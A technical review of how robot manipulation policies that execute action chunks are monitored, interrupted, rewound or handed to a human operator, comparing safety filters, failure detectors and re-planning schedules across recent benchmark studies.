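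To collect failures without damaging the robot, they build a digital twin, a realistic 3D model of the scene, from 100 photographs. They run the policy in this model about 500 times per task, with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of the runs fail.

At every step, TAIL-Safe scores whether the target object is visible, whether it looks familiar from the demonstrations, and how well the gripper is placed to grasp it. A small network combines these into one score h, giving more weight to visibility during the approach and to grasping near contact. A second network learns a value Q, which estimates the worst score still to come. Its training target is

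y_t = min(h_t, 0.99 · y_(t+1)),

starting from +1 at the end of a successful run or −1 at the end of a failed one. If the last three scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, a success gives targets of about 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A failure gives targets of about −0.97, −0.98 and −0.99, even though every score along the way looked fine.

While Q is zero or higher, the robot executes the policy's action. When Q is negative, TAIL-Safe adjusts the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps. An extra training term makes Q highest at the actions from successful runs, so the corrections lead back towards familiar behaviour. This addresses the problem Römer and colleagues found with barrier functions.

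On a real arm, the success rate rose from 20–25% to 100% on two tasks, picking up a candy and putting an object in a bowl, over 50 attempts each. The 25% figure can't be exact, since 25% of 50 is 12.5. The tests stayed within the range of changes used in training, and Ahmed and Begum report that Q becomes unreliable outside it. The digital twin had predicted success in 8% of real grasp failures.

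The TAIL-Safe paper also compares its method with a learned barrier function that recognized unsafe states almost as well. The barrier function's output was nearly flat in the unsafe region, so it gave little indication of how to get out. Only 6.9% of its corrections worked, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe, but the paper judged the corrections with TAIL-Safe's own value function, which favors TAIL-Safe. The time between a warning and a failure is unclear, because the main text gives 410 milliseconds and the appendix gives 23 milliseconds, which is less than one control step.

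Ahmed and Begum's conference abstract describes a set of states from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed", but the full paper's wording, "empirically succeeds", is more accurate. Even the proof that each correction raises Q has a gap, because it assumes that limiting Q's steepness also limits how quickly the steepness changes.

### What the guarantees depend on

The mathematical guarantees of PACS and the barrier functions hold only if their assumptions about the robot, its surroundings and the safety limit are true.

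The filter has to predict how the arm will move. PACS assumes a known bound on how far the arm strays from its planned motion. Agarwal's filter predicts the movement of the wrist and forearm from the gripper command, but the simulated arm can produce the same gripper motion with different joint movements. This filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm. A held object also changes the prediction, since a long ladle extends the arm's reach and a heavy pan can lengthen its braking distance.

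The filter also needs the obstacles' positions. In Agarwal's tests, the hazard moved at 50 millimetres a second and the filter updated its position every quarter of a second, so the hazard could move 12.5 millimetres between updates. The tracking also assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and doesn't turn much. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and claims no guarantee for moving hazards. PACS allows for errors up to a stated size, but not for a person the sensors miss. In the earlier example, a hand moving at 2.5 metres a second would require a distance of 29.5 centimetres, more than the 20.5 centimetres calculated for a slower hand.

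The filter also can enforce only limits stated in terms it can measure, such as distance or contact energy, which rules out a limit like "don't frighten the patient." Guards for software agents are similarly restricted to properties that a program can check. A distance limit can also conflict with the task, since a robot can't hand someone a cup while keeping away from their hand.

Finally, the filter needs something safe to do when it cannot approve the next action. The four systems respond differently:

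| System | Response when it finds no acceptable action |
|---|---|
| Agarwal's filter | Executes the policy's original action and logs the event |
| LIBERO-Safety's filter | Breaks the limit by the amount that costs least |
| PACS | Follows the last verified braking plan |
| TAIL-Safe | Stops searching after ten corrections |

Only PACS has a verified response in this situation, and that response is safe only if a stationary arm is safe. If the arm has pinned someone's hand, stopping limits the force of the impact but does not release the hand.

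Stopping the arm can also be unsafe when it is holding something. Römer and colleagues allowed joint accelerations of up to 10 radians per second squared on the planned motion. If a joint half a metre from the gripper brakes that hard, the gripper slows at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, which could loosen a weak grip. Stopping the arm doesn't keep a pan from slipping further if it is already slipping, and it can leave hot soup above a person's lap. Lowering the pan or moving it away requires a new motion, which the filter has to check separately.

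## Pausing, rewinding and handing control to a person

After stopping, a robot still has to finish its task. Resuming the interrupted chunk, as PATCH does, works if an obstacle was the only problem. If the policy itself made a mistake, resuming or re-planning from the same position may repeat it. The system can instead move the robot back to an earlier position and let the policy try again, or hand control to a person. Either way, the policy loses control for much longer than one chunk.

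### Returning to an earlier state

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines a failure detector with checkpoints the robot can return to. The detector, TIDE, runs the policy at every control step and compares the new chunk with the plan built from earlier chunks. Its score is the average squared difference, as in ActProbe. If the old plan puts a joint at 10, 12 and 14 degrees and the new chunk puts it at 10, 13 and 16, the score is (0 + 1 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.7.

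The threshold is the score that only one control step in 1,000 exceeded during ten successful attempts. This limits false alarms per step but, unlike conformal calibration on each attempt's highest score, doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms per attempt. When Zheng and colleagues lowered the threshold so that 5% of steps exceeded it, TIDE's balanced accuracy fell from 95% to 51%, which is about chance.

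Before deployment, a vision-language model watches the demonstration videos and marks moments from which the robot could restart, such as just after a grasp closes. The system stores the policy's image features for a typical example of each. During an attempt, it works as follows:

1. It compares the current features with every checkpoint and records the arm's joint command at the closest match.
2. A checkpoint becomes available once the match has not improved for 30 steps, which suggests that the robot has passed it.
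3. After an alarm, the arm moves directly to the position recorded for the latest available checkpoint.
4. The system clears the queued actions and the old plan, and the policy starts again from a new image.

If someone reopens a drawer that the robot has closed, the scene again resembles an earlier checkpoint, and the system can switch back to that checkpoint.

The table gives average success over six real-world two-armed tasks, with 20 attempts per task and condition. In the disturbed attempts, a person moved objects or reopened drawers until part of the task had visibly failed.

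| Version | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| TIDE, going back only until the score drops | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| FAIL-Detect, going back to a checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| TIDE, going back to a checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |

The choice of return point mattered much more than the choice of detector. A low score means only that the policy's plans agree again, and they may still be wrong. TIDE also needs a policy fast enough to run at every step, or it has the same delay as any other boundary monitor.

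A simpler method without checkpoints has also worked. In Landeg and Tambe's *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a small network predicts failure from the VLA model's activations, as in SAFE. After an alarm, the arm retraces its recent motion, either for a fixed number of steps or until the predicted risk falls below a second, lower threshold. The system reverses the movements the arm actually made rather than the commands it was given, because reversing a command that an obstacle had blocked would try to undo a movement that never happened.

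On LIBERO's suite of long tasks, this raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5 and from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST. The unassisted policies had the same time limit, so extra time does not explain the gains. Unlike TIDE, the network learned from failed attempts, which may be why retracing helped here but not in the Rewind-IL comparison.

Rewinding is harder to justify when the policy rarely fails. On one short suite, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure. Landeg and Tambe point out that if rewinding spoiled 1% of those successes, it would cause more failures than it prevented, even if it rescued every failed run.

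### What going back cannot restore

Both methods return the arm to an earlier position, but not the objects around it. A cup that has slid across the table stays where it is, although the policy may still be able to grasp it there. If the robot retraces its motion past the moment of a grasp, the gripper reopens and drops whatever it holds. Zheng and colleagues assume that nothing blocks the direct path back, and they leave it to future work to check the scene before the arm returns. The vision-language model approved moments in the demonstrations but does not check the scene after a failure.

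*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes less visible failures, in which the objects barely move but the gripper's pose or its contact with an object has changed, so the original actions no longer work. People who took over in such cases sometimes repositioned the gripper before touching the object again. In one of the failed recoveries that *RESETTLE* (2026) reports, the robot remained caught in a drawer.

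A robot arm cannot undo spilling soup, cutting a cable or mixing two liquids, so an overseer has to check such actions before the robot executes them.

A person can't rescue every attempt either. In an exploratory test in *RoboRecover* (2026), a human operator took over simulated robots that had gone off course and completed 82% of 50 scenarios. When the policy kept control until a monitor raised an alarm, the operator completed 88%. The difference is three attempts, too few to show that waiting helps.

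### AutoIntervene: when to hand over and when to hand back

Most systems rely on the operator to notice trouble. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, automate both the handover and the return. Their monitor has a memory of successful behaviour, in which each entry pairs the camera-image features at one moment with the 40 actions that followed. The entries initially come from every moment of the 30 demonstrations used to train the policy. At each check:

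1. The policy proposes a chunk of 100 actions from the latest images, and the monitor takes the first 40.
2. The monitor finds up to 16 entries with the most similar images. The robot has three cameras, and the least similar view counts, so a good match in one view cannot hide a mismatch in another.
3. For each of the robot's two arms, the monitor selects the three entries whose actions are closest to the proposal. It keeps the arm with the larger average distance.
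4. That average distance is the action-risk score. The average image similarity of the same three entries is the visual-support score.

Suppose the three distances are 2, 3 and 4 for the left arm and 7, 8 and 12 for the right. The right arm determines the action risk, which is 9. If the right arm's three entries have image similarities of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85, the visual support is 0.88. The monitor averages the risk over the last five checks but uses only the latest visual support, so that a sudden change shows immediately.

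The thresholds come from six expert demonstrations kept out of the training data and the memory. While the policy is in control, the monitor rejects a proposed chunk if its visual support is below the 5th percentile of the expert scores or its risk is above the 95th. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps proposing chunks in the background, and the monitor accepts one only if its support reaches the 30th percentile and its risk is no higher than the 70th. Control passes to the operator after two rejections in a row and returns to the policy after two acceptances in a row. The stricter standard for returning control to the policy helps prevent control from switching back and forth.

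The monitor also searches different parts of its memory in the two directions. A gripper approaching a box to open it can look much like one approaching to close it. If the monitor searched the whole memory while the policy was in control, it might approve an action from the wrong stage of the task. It therefore searches the whole memory once to pick 16 matching demonstrations, then searches only a short window ahead in each. The windows can only move forward, so if the robot keeps repeating a failed grasp, they eventually run out and the monitor counts a rejection. When Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that the grasp failed, the monitor handed over control in all ten attempts with moving windows and in 30% of attempts without them.

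An operator can undo a step, finish it or skip ahead, so the task may be at any stage when the correction ends. The monitor therefore searches the whole memory before returning control to the policy.

Control can also return to the policy faster than it passes to the operator. The monitor checks five times a second under policy control, so a handover comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first rejection. Under operator control it checks 30 times a second, and control can return 0.03 seconds after the first acceptance. Two images that close together are nearly identical, so the second acceptance adds little protection against returning too early. The action-risk score adds more. On a lid-opening task, every return was correct when the monitor used both scores, but only 56% were correct without action risk.

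In the same test, the full monitor correctly handed control to a person in all ten attempts in which someone had moved the box by 5 centimetres, and it did not interrupt any of ten normal attempts. Handing over up to three seconds after the failed grasp still counted as correct. With only ten normal attempts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%.

### Results on nine real tasks

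Tang and Zhi used the operator's corrections to retrain the policy, with five successful assisted attempts per task in each round. They compared this with manual takeovers on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. The table gives averages over 25 attempts per task, in which each policy worked without help:

| Training data | Success | Added operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
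| The same plus 10 full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |
| Manual takeovers, one round | 45.7% | 77.7 s |
| Manual takeovers, two rounds | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| AutoIntervene, one round | 59.4% | 66.1 s |
| AutoIntervene, two rounds | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

After two rounds, AutoIntervene was ahead of manual takeovers on five tasks and one attempt behind on the other two. Chance in the test attempts is unlikely to explain the overall lead, but training on a different set of five attempts per round might have changed it. Tang and Zhi suggest that manual takeovers did worse because people keep control after the problem is solved, which fills the new data with situations the policy already handles. They did not test this explanation separately.

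The time savings are less certain. The first-round times for two of the tasks are identical under both methods, which looks like a copying error. The figures also count only the time the operator spent moving the robot, not the time spent standing by.

The other two tasks were longer and had no manual comparison. Three rounds of AutoIntervene raised success from 28% to 88% when packing two towels in a box, and from 8% to 48% when bagging towels and a cable. Adding ten full demonstrations instead raised success to 52% and 28%, respectively.

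### What chunking changes for a human supervisor

A person can take longer to react than a robot takes to execute a chunk. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), operators took about two seconds on average to react to a robot's mistake. At 50 Hz, that is 100 control steps, or two chunks of 50 actions. If the supervisor's screen updates only at chunk boundaries, the delay grows by up to half a second with s = 25, and by up to 3.3 seconds for a robot that executes 100 actions at 30 Hz. The supervisor therefore needs live video or a view of what the robot is about to do.

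*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a system that draws the gripper's planned path over the real workspace in the operator's headset. Each chunk covers 1.5 seconds, but a new one replaces it after half a second. The preview can therefore give at most 1.5 seconds of warning, and the robot will probably never execute the last second of the path shown.

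A takeover must cancel the queued actions. Suppose a person takes over at step 35 of the running example and returns control at step 135. If the queue has not been cleared, the robot resumes with the action planned for step 35. If the commands are absolute positions, the arm jumps back to where it was when the person took over. If they are relative movements, the arm makes the old movement from a new position. The system must also discard any chunk the model was still computing at the takeover, because executing it could override the person's control.

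In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) let the operator override a diffusion policy by pressing a trigger and return control by releasing it. They describe the override as immediate but did not measure its delay.

The robot can also jerk when the operator's hand pose doesn't match the robot's. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, measured this on robot hands with 21 joints. When control switched directly to the operator's hand pose, the robot often dropped its tool or let go of a drill trigger. Their method copies only the operator's movements since the takeover, so the robot's hand stays still if the operator's does. The average jump in the commands fell by 99.8% when the robot held a bread clip and by 99.0% when it held a drill. AutoIntervene avoids the mismatch by making the control arms that the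 operator holds follow the robot while the policy is in charge.

When the person releases control, the policy needs a chunk that starts from where they left the arm. If the model starts computing that chunk only then, the robot must hold still for d steps. PHIL and AutoIntervene avoid this wait by running the policy in the background. However, PHIL returns control without waiting for the next scheduled call, so the chunk it uses can be almost half a second old. A person moving the arm at 10 centimetres a second could have moved it nearly 5 centimetres in that time.

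Real-time chunking needs a further change because it starts each new chunk with a frozen section of actions from the old one. After a takeover, that section must contain the commands the robot actually received from the person. *SmoothRL* (2026), a method for training robots during asynchronous execution, also separates executed actions from planned ones. It updates the policy only through the new actions that the robot executed, and leaves out those that the next chunk replaced.

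### Interventions as training data

A takeover shows the policy how to recover from its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely cover. Moletta and colleagues started with 20 demonstrations and added either 40 more or 40 short takeovers. With takeovers, the robot put a pen in a box in 90–100% of attempts, depending on the camera, compared with 60–70% with full demonstrations. It also scooped 49 grams of rice in 45 seconds, compared with 41, although the rice data took only about half as long to record. Each result comes from ten attempts.

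Policies learn less from corrections when the intervention comes late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid, without action chunks, on equal amounts of early and late correction data from a programmed expert. Its average reward was 4,165 with early interventions and 3,343 with late ones. A late correction shows the policy how to escape an imminent failure, but not how to avoid getting into that situation.

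Training on early takeovers also makes a policy less likely to attempt a recovery when nothing has gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that policies trained on late corrections made these unneeded recovery movements about ten times as often as policies trained on previewed corrections. But earlier corrections did not reliably raise success when the policy simply imitated them. On towel folding, the success rate was 40% with previewed corrections and 48% with late ones.

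The larger gains came from also using the chunks that the operator had rejected. While the person is in control, PHIL records each chunk the policy proposes and pairs it with the H actions the robot actually executed from the same moment. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β · (error on the rejected chunk − error on the executed chunk)),

where σ is the logistic function, β sets how sharply the two errors are compared, and "error" is the policy's usual imitation loss. With β = 1, this is 0.69 if the errors are equal and 0.13 if the rejected chunk's error is higher by 2. On the same previewed corrections, this raised towel-folding success from 40% to 68%. The method is fragile, though. With a mix of previewed and late corrections, success fell to between 0% and 20% on all four tasks, while plain imitation did better with the mix than with either kind alone.

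People do not always choose better actions than the robot. When eight people supervised a simulated robot in *Q-OIL* (2026), their action was better in only 52–70% of corrections. Smaller corrections may help. Li, Huang and colleagues found that policies generally learned more when a person nudged the policy's motion than when they took over completely, though each policy was tested only ten times per task.

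### How interventions bias later monitors

Developers can also use takeovers to train the next monitor, by labeling the moments before a takeover as bad and all others as good. But a takeover depends on the person as well as the robot. *MILE* (2025) models the person's decision using what they expect the robot to do, how much effort it takes to step in and how serious a mistake would be. A monitor trained on such data may flag a bad grasp on a glass jar but miss the same grasp on a plastic one, where a mistake is less serious.

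The absence of a takeover is weak evidence that the policy was acting well. In a simulated driving test by Zhu and colleagues, a policy trained with a method that treats moments without intervention as good, except for the 30 steps before each takeover, crashed or left the road in every run. A policy trained simply to imitate the corrections did so in 85% of runs. With the researchers' own method, which asks people afterwards roughly how late they took over, the figure was 34%.

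PHIL has the opposite problem. It treats every chunk shown during a takeover as rejected, except the last one before the person gives back control. If they are slow to do that, it records good chunks as bad examples.

A successful rescue also hides a failure by the policy. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts would fail without help and a person rescues 15 of them. The records show 95 successes, and a monitor trained on final outcomes learns to treat the 15 rescued situations as safe. Counting every takeover as a failure would instead mislabel the attempts where the takeover was unnecessary. *Physical AI* recommends recording the state that prompted a rescue, the intended action and the verified outcome, which would at least let a developer separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones.

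After each round, AutoIntervene adds the operator's corrections from successful attempts to the memory that defines acceptable behaviour. A clumsy correction can therefore become a reference for later checks if the attempt succeeds. If the monitor misses a failure, the operator doesn't take over, and the next round gains no data about that failure. The monitor recalculates its thresholds each round, but always on the same six expert demonstrations, which may contain few of the recovery situations now in the memory.

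Retraining the policy can also make an old monitor nearly useless. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), the AUROC of a monitor that was not updated fell from 0.62 to 0.54 on recordings of real robots after an unannounced policy switch. The paper's remedy is to keep refitting the monitor's last stage on new labelled attempts, but rescued attempts have no reliable label. Where failure is harmless, a developer can get the missing labels by letting some flagged attempts continue without intervention.

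## How re-planning and interruption schedules compare in robots

Cutting a chunk short helps only if the policy's new plan is better than the actions it replaces. Most tests of truncation don't isolate this effect, because the methods they test also change the next chunk or add policy calls. Three studies from autumn 2026 come closer to isolating it. Two change the scene partway through a simulated task and compare the result with a run that is identical up to that moment. The third varies the schedule for one policy on moving objects, including cubes on a real conveyor belt.

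### Changing the scene mid-task

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. The two runs in a pair share the starting state, the random seed and every action until the gripper comes near the relevant object. One run then continues undisturbed. In the other, the simulator makes one lasting change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera, adding noise to the image or putting an obstacle in the way.

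All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. A small drop does not always mean that a policy is robust. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but it failed 56% of the cases it had solved undisturbed. Moving the target lowered scores the most for eleven of the policies, while new lighting or an obstacle usually lowered them by only a few points.

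For six policies, Zhang, Jin and colleagues counted how many old actions the robot executed from its queue between the change and its next observation. The averages ranged from 2.0 to 7.5, close to the (s − 1)/2 expected if the changes came at random points in a chunk. Even a monitor that detected every change instantly could therefore have saved only a few steps on average.

Some failures did not involve old actions. In a separate test across three policies, there were 84 cases where the policy succeeded both without a disturbance and with the camera shifted from the start, but failed when the camera shifted mid-task. In 13 of these cases, the robot executed no old actions after the shift.

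### Looking more or less often

Zhang, Jin and colleagues then varied s for four policies on 800 of the pairs. Each cell gives the success rate in percent without and with the change:

| Policy | H | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 | s = 12 | s = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Same as s | 21.9 / 10.8 | 40.0 / 19.0 | 52.4 / 29.5 | 57.6 / 34.6 | 60.4 / 39.2 |
| π0.5 | 10 | 74.1 / 61.1 | 77.2 / 64.1 | 80.0 / 67.2 | – | – |
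| GR00T N1.7 | Same as s | 61.2 / 41.9 | 66.2 / 48.2 | 69.2 / 51.4 | 65.5 / 53.2 | 66.1 / 50.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 32 | 38.2 / 18.2 | 47.4 / 25.0 | 47.6 / 28.0 | 46.8 / 26.4 | 43.9 / 25.9 |

In all 18 settings, the success rate was 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower when the scene changed than when it did not. No policy did best at s = 2, even when the scene changed. X-VLA's success rate after a change rose from 10.8% to 39.2% as it took new observations less often.

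The X-VLA and GR00T rows do not isolate the effect of looking, because H changed along with s. At s = 2, X-VLA predicted only two actions, which may be worse than the first two actions of a longer chunk. For π0.5 and Fast-WAM, H stayed the same, and s = 2 was still the worst setting both with and without the change.

The gap between the two success rates can also be misleading. X-VLA's gap was smallest at s = 2, where it rarely succeeded even when undisturbed. It kept 49% of its undisturbed success rate there, compared with 65% at s = 16. By the share of success kept, all four policies coped worst with the change at s = 2 or s = 4.

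Each value of s applied from the first step, so changing s also changed the path the robot took before the moment of change. The sweep therefore compares schedules kept for the whole run and does not test a single interruption at the right moment.

### Continuing, discarding or rewinding

Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, tested that directly with ten policies on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row, such as stacking a block or switching off a light. Each case has three runs that are identical until the affected instruction begins:

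- In the first, nothing changes.
- In the second, the change is in place when the instruction begins.
- In the third, the same change arrives while the robot is moving.

The second run shows how much worse the policy performs in a changed scene. Comparing it with the third shows whether it matters that the change happened mid-motion.

Changes to what the robot sees, such as camera noise or new lighting, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they began mid-motion than when they were present from the start. Changes to the objects or the robot itself reduced it by 0.6 points more when they began mid-motion, but that difference could be due to chance.

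For changes in what the robot sees, Pakdamansavoji added two responses at the exact moment of the change. The simulator either discarded the queued actions, so that the policy planned again from the changed view, or also returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction. No monitor was involved, so the test separates the value of a response from the difficulty of detecting the change. The table compares each response with simply continuing:

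| Policy | s | Effect of discarding the queue (points) | Effect of rewinding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 20 | −4.7 | −6.2 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 19 | −5.1 | −20.4 |
| UniVLA | 12 | −2.1 | −9.2 |
| FLOWER | 10 | −1.5 | −5.7 |
| MoDE | 10 | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| π0.5 | 5 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Four other policies | 1 | No queue | −4.0 to −8.1 |

Rewinding hurt every policy, and none of the ten results is likely to be due to chance. The evidence on discarding is weaker. Only the losses for X-VLA and FLOWER are clearly different from zero, and Pakdamansavoji notes that effects of a few points are about as large as the differences between training runs of the same policy.

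Discarding the queued actions can hurt here because the policy planned them from a clean image. Camera noise does not move the block, so those actions still lead to the right place, while a new plan is based on a noisy image. With noise at four times the usual strength, discarding FLOWER's queue lowered its score by 11.6 points, though this result is based on only about 40 cases. Under the interruption theorem for options, stopping is justified only when choosing again is worth more than continuing, and in these cases it was worth less.

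Rewinding also undoes the arm's progress and uses up time. Each instruction has a limit of 360 steps, and the rewound robot had to start again with whatever was left. 3D Diffuser Actor, which normally has 1,200 steps, lost the most, at 20.4 points. A comparison with equal time limits suggests that about 11 of those points were lost because it ran out of steps.

These results are compatible with the large gains from returning to a checkpoint in the Rewind-IL experiments. The robot in those experiments went back after part of the task had visibly failed, whereas the robot here went back as soon as the view changed, even if it would have finished the instruction anyway.

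### When an object has moved

Discarding the queue should help most when an object has moved, because the old actions lead to the wrong place, but the evidence for this is limited. Pakdamansavoji tested it on three policies in an exploratory experiment with 67 to 79 physical changes per policy. Discarding the queue changed success by +5.8 points for X-VLA, +1.3 for FLOWER and −3.0 for MoDE. None of these differs reliably from zero, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for X-VLA runs from −4.4 to +16.4 points.

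The benefit may be small because most failures came after the robot had begun to react, as recordings of the gripper's path suggest. After a target block moved, the gripper usually turned towards the block's new position within a few steps. It passed close to the old position in only 27 of 150 failed runs.

Moving the target mid-motion also lowered success about as much as having it in the new place from the start, with a difference of at most 2.3 points for any of the ten policies. Stale actions may still do some harm that progress made before the move offsets, but much of the loss seems to come from the new scene itself, which remains difficult even with a fresh image. Even when a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one if the change had occurred.

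Another kind of disturbance is a new instruction, which might come from a human supervisor. In a small exploratory test, policies' completion rate for a new instruction was 9.4 percentage points lower when it arrived mid-motion than when they had it from the start. The policies finished the old task instead in only 4 of 38 failed runs.

### A gate that compares old and new plans

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the robot when the scene has changed. Pakdamansavoji therefore also tested a gate that has to decide for itself. The test used FLOWER, a VLA model that predicts and executes ten actions at a time:

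1. Every two steps, the policy computes a fresh chunk from the latest image.
2. The gate measures the distance between each of the first five new actions and the queued action for the same step, then averages the five distances.
3. If the average exceeds 0.872, the fresh chunk replaces the queue. Otherwise, the robot continues with the old actions.

If the five distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7, the average is 0.9 and the gate replaces the queue. The threshold is the value that only 1% of 9,759 comparisons exceeded when nothing had changed.

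A 60-step instruction involves 30 comparisons. If these are independent, the 1% false-trigger rate per comparison gives a 26% chance of at least one false trigger during the instruction. But a false trigger only replaces one reasonable plan with another. Over 200 undisturbed chains of five instructions, the robot completed an average of 4.550 instructions per chain with the gate and 4.545 without it.

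The main drawback of frequent re-planning is the extra computation. The policy makes five calls per ten steps instead of one, and the runs took about five times as long. In the simulator, a new chunk can take effect at the next step, but a real robot would have to wait d steps for it.

The table shows how much success each response recovered, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

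| Type of change | Cases | Success without the change | Success with the change | Discarding at the true moment | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 130 | 97.7% | 89.2% | +2.3 (−2.3 to +7.1) | +1.5 (−2.4 to +5.6) |
| Perceptual | 272 | 95.2% | 91.2% | 0.0 (−2.3 to +2.3) | −1.8 (−3.8 to 0.0) |

After physical changes, discarding the queue with perfect timing recovered 2.3 of the 8.5 lost points, and the gate recovered 1.5. Either result could be due to chance. The test would need at least 540 cases, about four times as many as it had, to distinguish a gain of 2.3 points from zero.

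The gate may have done slight harm after perceptual changes. A corrupted image can make the new plan differ from the old one even when the old one is still good, and the gate always favors the new one. Pakdamansavoji proposes a gate that responds only if the change matters to the task.

FLOWER's queue never holds more than ten actions, so discarding it could not help or hurt much. The gate might matter more for a policy that executes 50 actions per chunk.

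### Objects that keep moving

In both benchmarks, the scene changes once, but on a moving conveyor belt every plan starts to go out of date immediately. Li, Han and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had a robot arm running π0.5 pick a red cube from a belt carrying three cubes and put it in a bowl. The belt stood still or moved at 2.5 or 5 centimetres a second. The robot made 45 attempts in each setting, with H = 20 and 20 actions a second.

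The best s depended on how long they had trained the policy. After 1,000 training steps, the policy did best at s = 5, with 71.1% success. After 5,000 steps, it did best at s = 15, with 66.7%. The second version barely moved during the first steps of each chunk. With a short s, the robot saw almost the same scene at each look and planned the same slow start again. The waste shows even in this version's successful attempts:

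| Schedule | Policy calls | Time from image to first new action | Time per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 5 | 61.0 | 0.145 s | 15.1 s |
| s = 10 | 22.5 | 0.144 s | 11.0 s |
| s = 15 | 12.1 | 0.143 s | 8.6 s |
| Adaptive Action Chunking | 12.1 | 0.285 s | 7.4 s |

Adaptive Action Chunking, which sets s from the disagreement among 20 sampled chunks, never beat the best fixed s, and it did badly on the stationary and fast belts. Its successful attempts were quick, but the time per attempt excludes failures. Sampling doubled the delay, adding 0.14 seconds, in which a cube on the fast belt moves 7 millimetres.

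However, the cube's motion cannot explain the failures on the stationary belt, which Li, Han and colleagues attribute to the entropy signal. Samples can disagree because several plans would work, as with the two coffee pots, or because the scene is new to the policy, and a new image resolves neither kind of disagreement. But a confident policy produces little entropy even just before the cube moves out of reach. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) proposes comparing the predicted consequences of the candidate chunks instead of their actions, so that two routes to the same result could count as agreement.

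Short horizons helped mainly under asynchronous execution. At a horizon of s = 10, two synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of attempts, while the asynchronous methods reached 60–75%. One of the two synchronous policies, PUMA, adds information about recent object motion to π0.5. When it ran asynchronously, it succeeded in 60–70% of attempts at every s tested.

The pauses account for much of this. If a call takes 0.3 seconds, roughly the time measured for synchronous π0.5 on another task, then with s = 10 the robot moves for 0.5 seconds and stands still for 0.3 while the belt carries the cube away. With s = 50, it moves for 2.5 seconds between pauses of the same length.

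Other parts of the set-up mattered as much as s. ABPolicy, which fits each new path smoothly to the movements just executed, performed best on the belt. When the robot executed 30 actions a second instead of 20, ABPolicy's success on the fast belt rose from 2 of 15 attempts to 14 of 15, because the cube moved less during each chunk. Real-time chunking did as well as FASTER, although FASTER delivers its first actions much sooner.

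A better schedule improved success at least as much as additional training did. Training a second network to steer the 1,000-step policy raised success from 48.9% to between 64% and 69%, while changing s to 5 gave 71.1% without any training.

Each success rate comes from 45 attempts and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the exact best values of s are uncertain. Li, Han and colleagues adapted the published methods to π0.5 instead of reproducing them in full, so their result for Adaptive Action Chunking may partly reflect their adaptation.

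### Why truncation can still help

VLA-Corrector, which cuts chunks short when the camera view departs from its prediction, raised π0.5's success rate on RoboTwin from 65.4% to 73.1%. In CALVIN-MAX, discarding the queued actions never produced a clear gain. The experiments differ in several ways, so the results can both hold despite seeming to conflict.

The two studies differ in the length of the commitment. Pan and colleagues interrupt chunks of 50 actions. A change at a random point in such a chunk leaves an average of 24 or 25 old actions to run, far more than the two to seven in the *LIBERO-MAX* recordings. On MetaWorld, shorter fixed horizons did better for all three policies they tested, including π0.5. In the *LIBERO-MAX* sweep, however, π0.5 improved as s rose from 2 to 8. Shortening the horizon seems to help when it goes from 50 actions to 10, but not from 8 to 2.

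Whether truncation is suitable also depends on the kind of disturbance. It suits a missed grasp, because the camera image is still good and the remaining plan is useless. When the camera becomes noisy, the image is poor but the remaining plan is still useful. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) reports failures at both a high and a low value of s on a real robot stacking cubes. With s = 50, the robot missed its grasp and carried on, while with s = 5 it grasped the cube but stalled before moving it. These are single attempts, so they show that both failures occur but not how often.

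How much an interruption helps also depends on the plan that follows it. At similar call rates, most of the gain that Pan and colleagues measured came from guiding the new chunk, not from the timing of the truncation. After discarding the pending actions, *RESETTLE* executes one recovery action before it gives the policy a new image.

Better input can improve a policy's success without changing when it re-plans. Zhang, Jin and colleagues cleaned noisy images before they reached X-VLA, which still executed 30 actions before re-planning. The success rate after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, while the rate in undisturbed runs hardly changed.

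The reported gain also depends on the baseline. About half of VLA-Corrector's lead on RoboTwin disappeared when it was compared with a shorter fixed s that used the same computing time. A default s can be easy to beat, since Huang and colleagues found that the best fixed value varies with task length and evaluation set-up. Even within one attempt at placing a shoe, the values set by Nie and colleagues' method ranged from 14 to 37.

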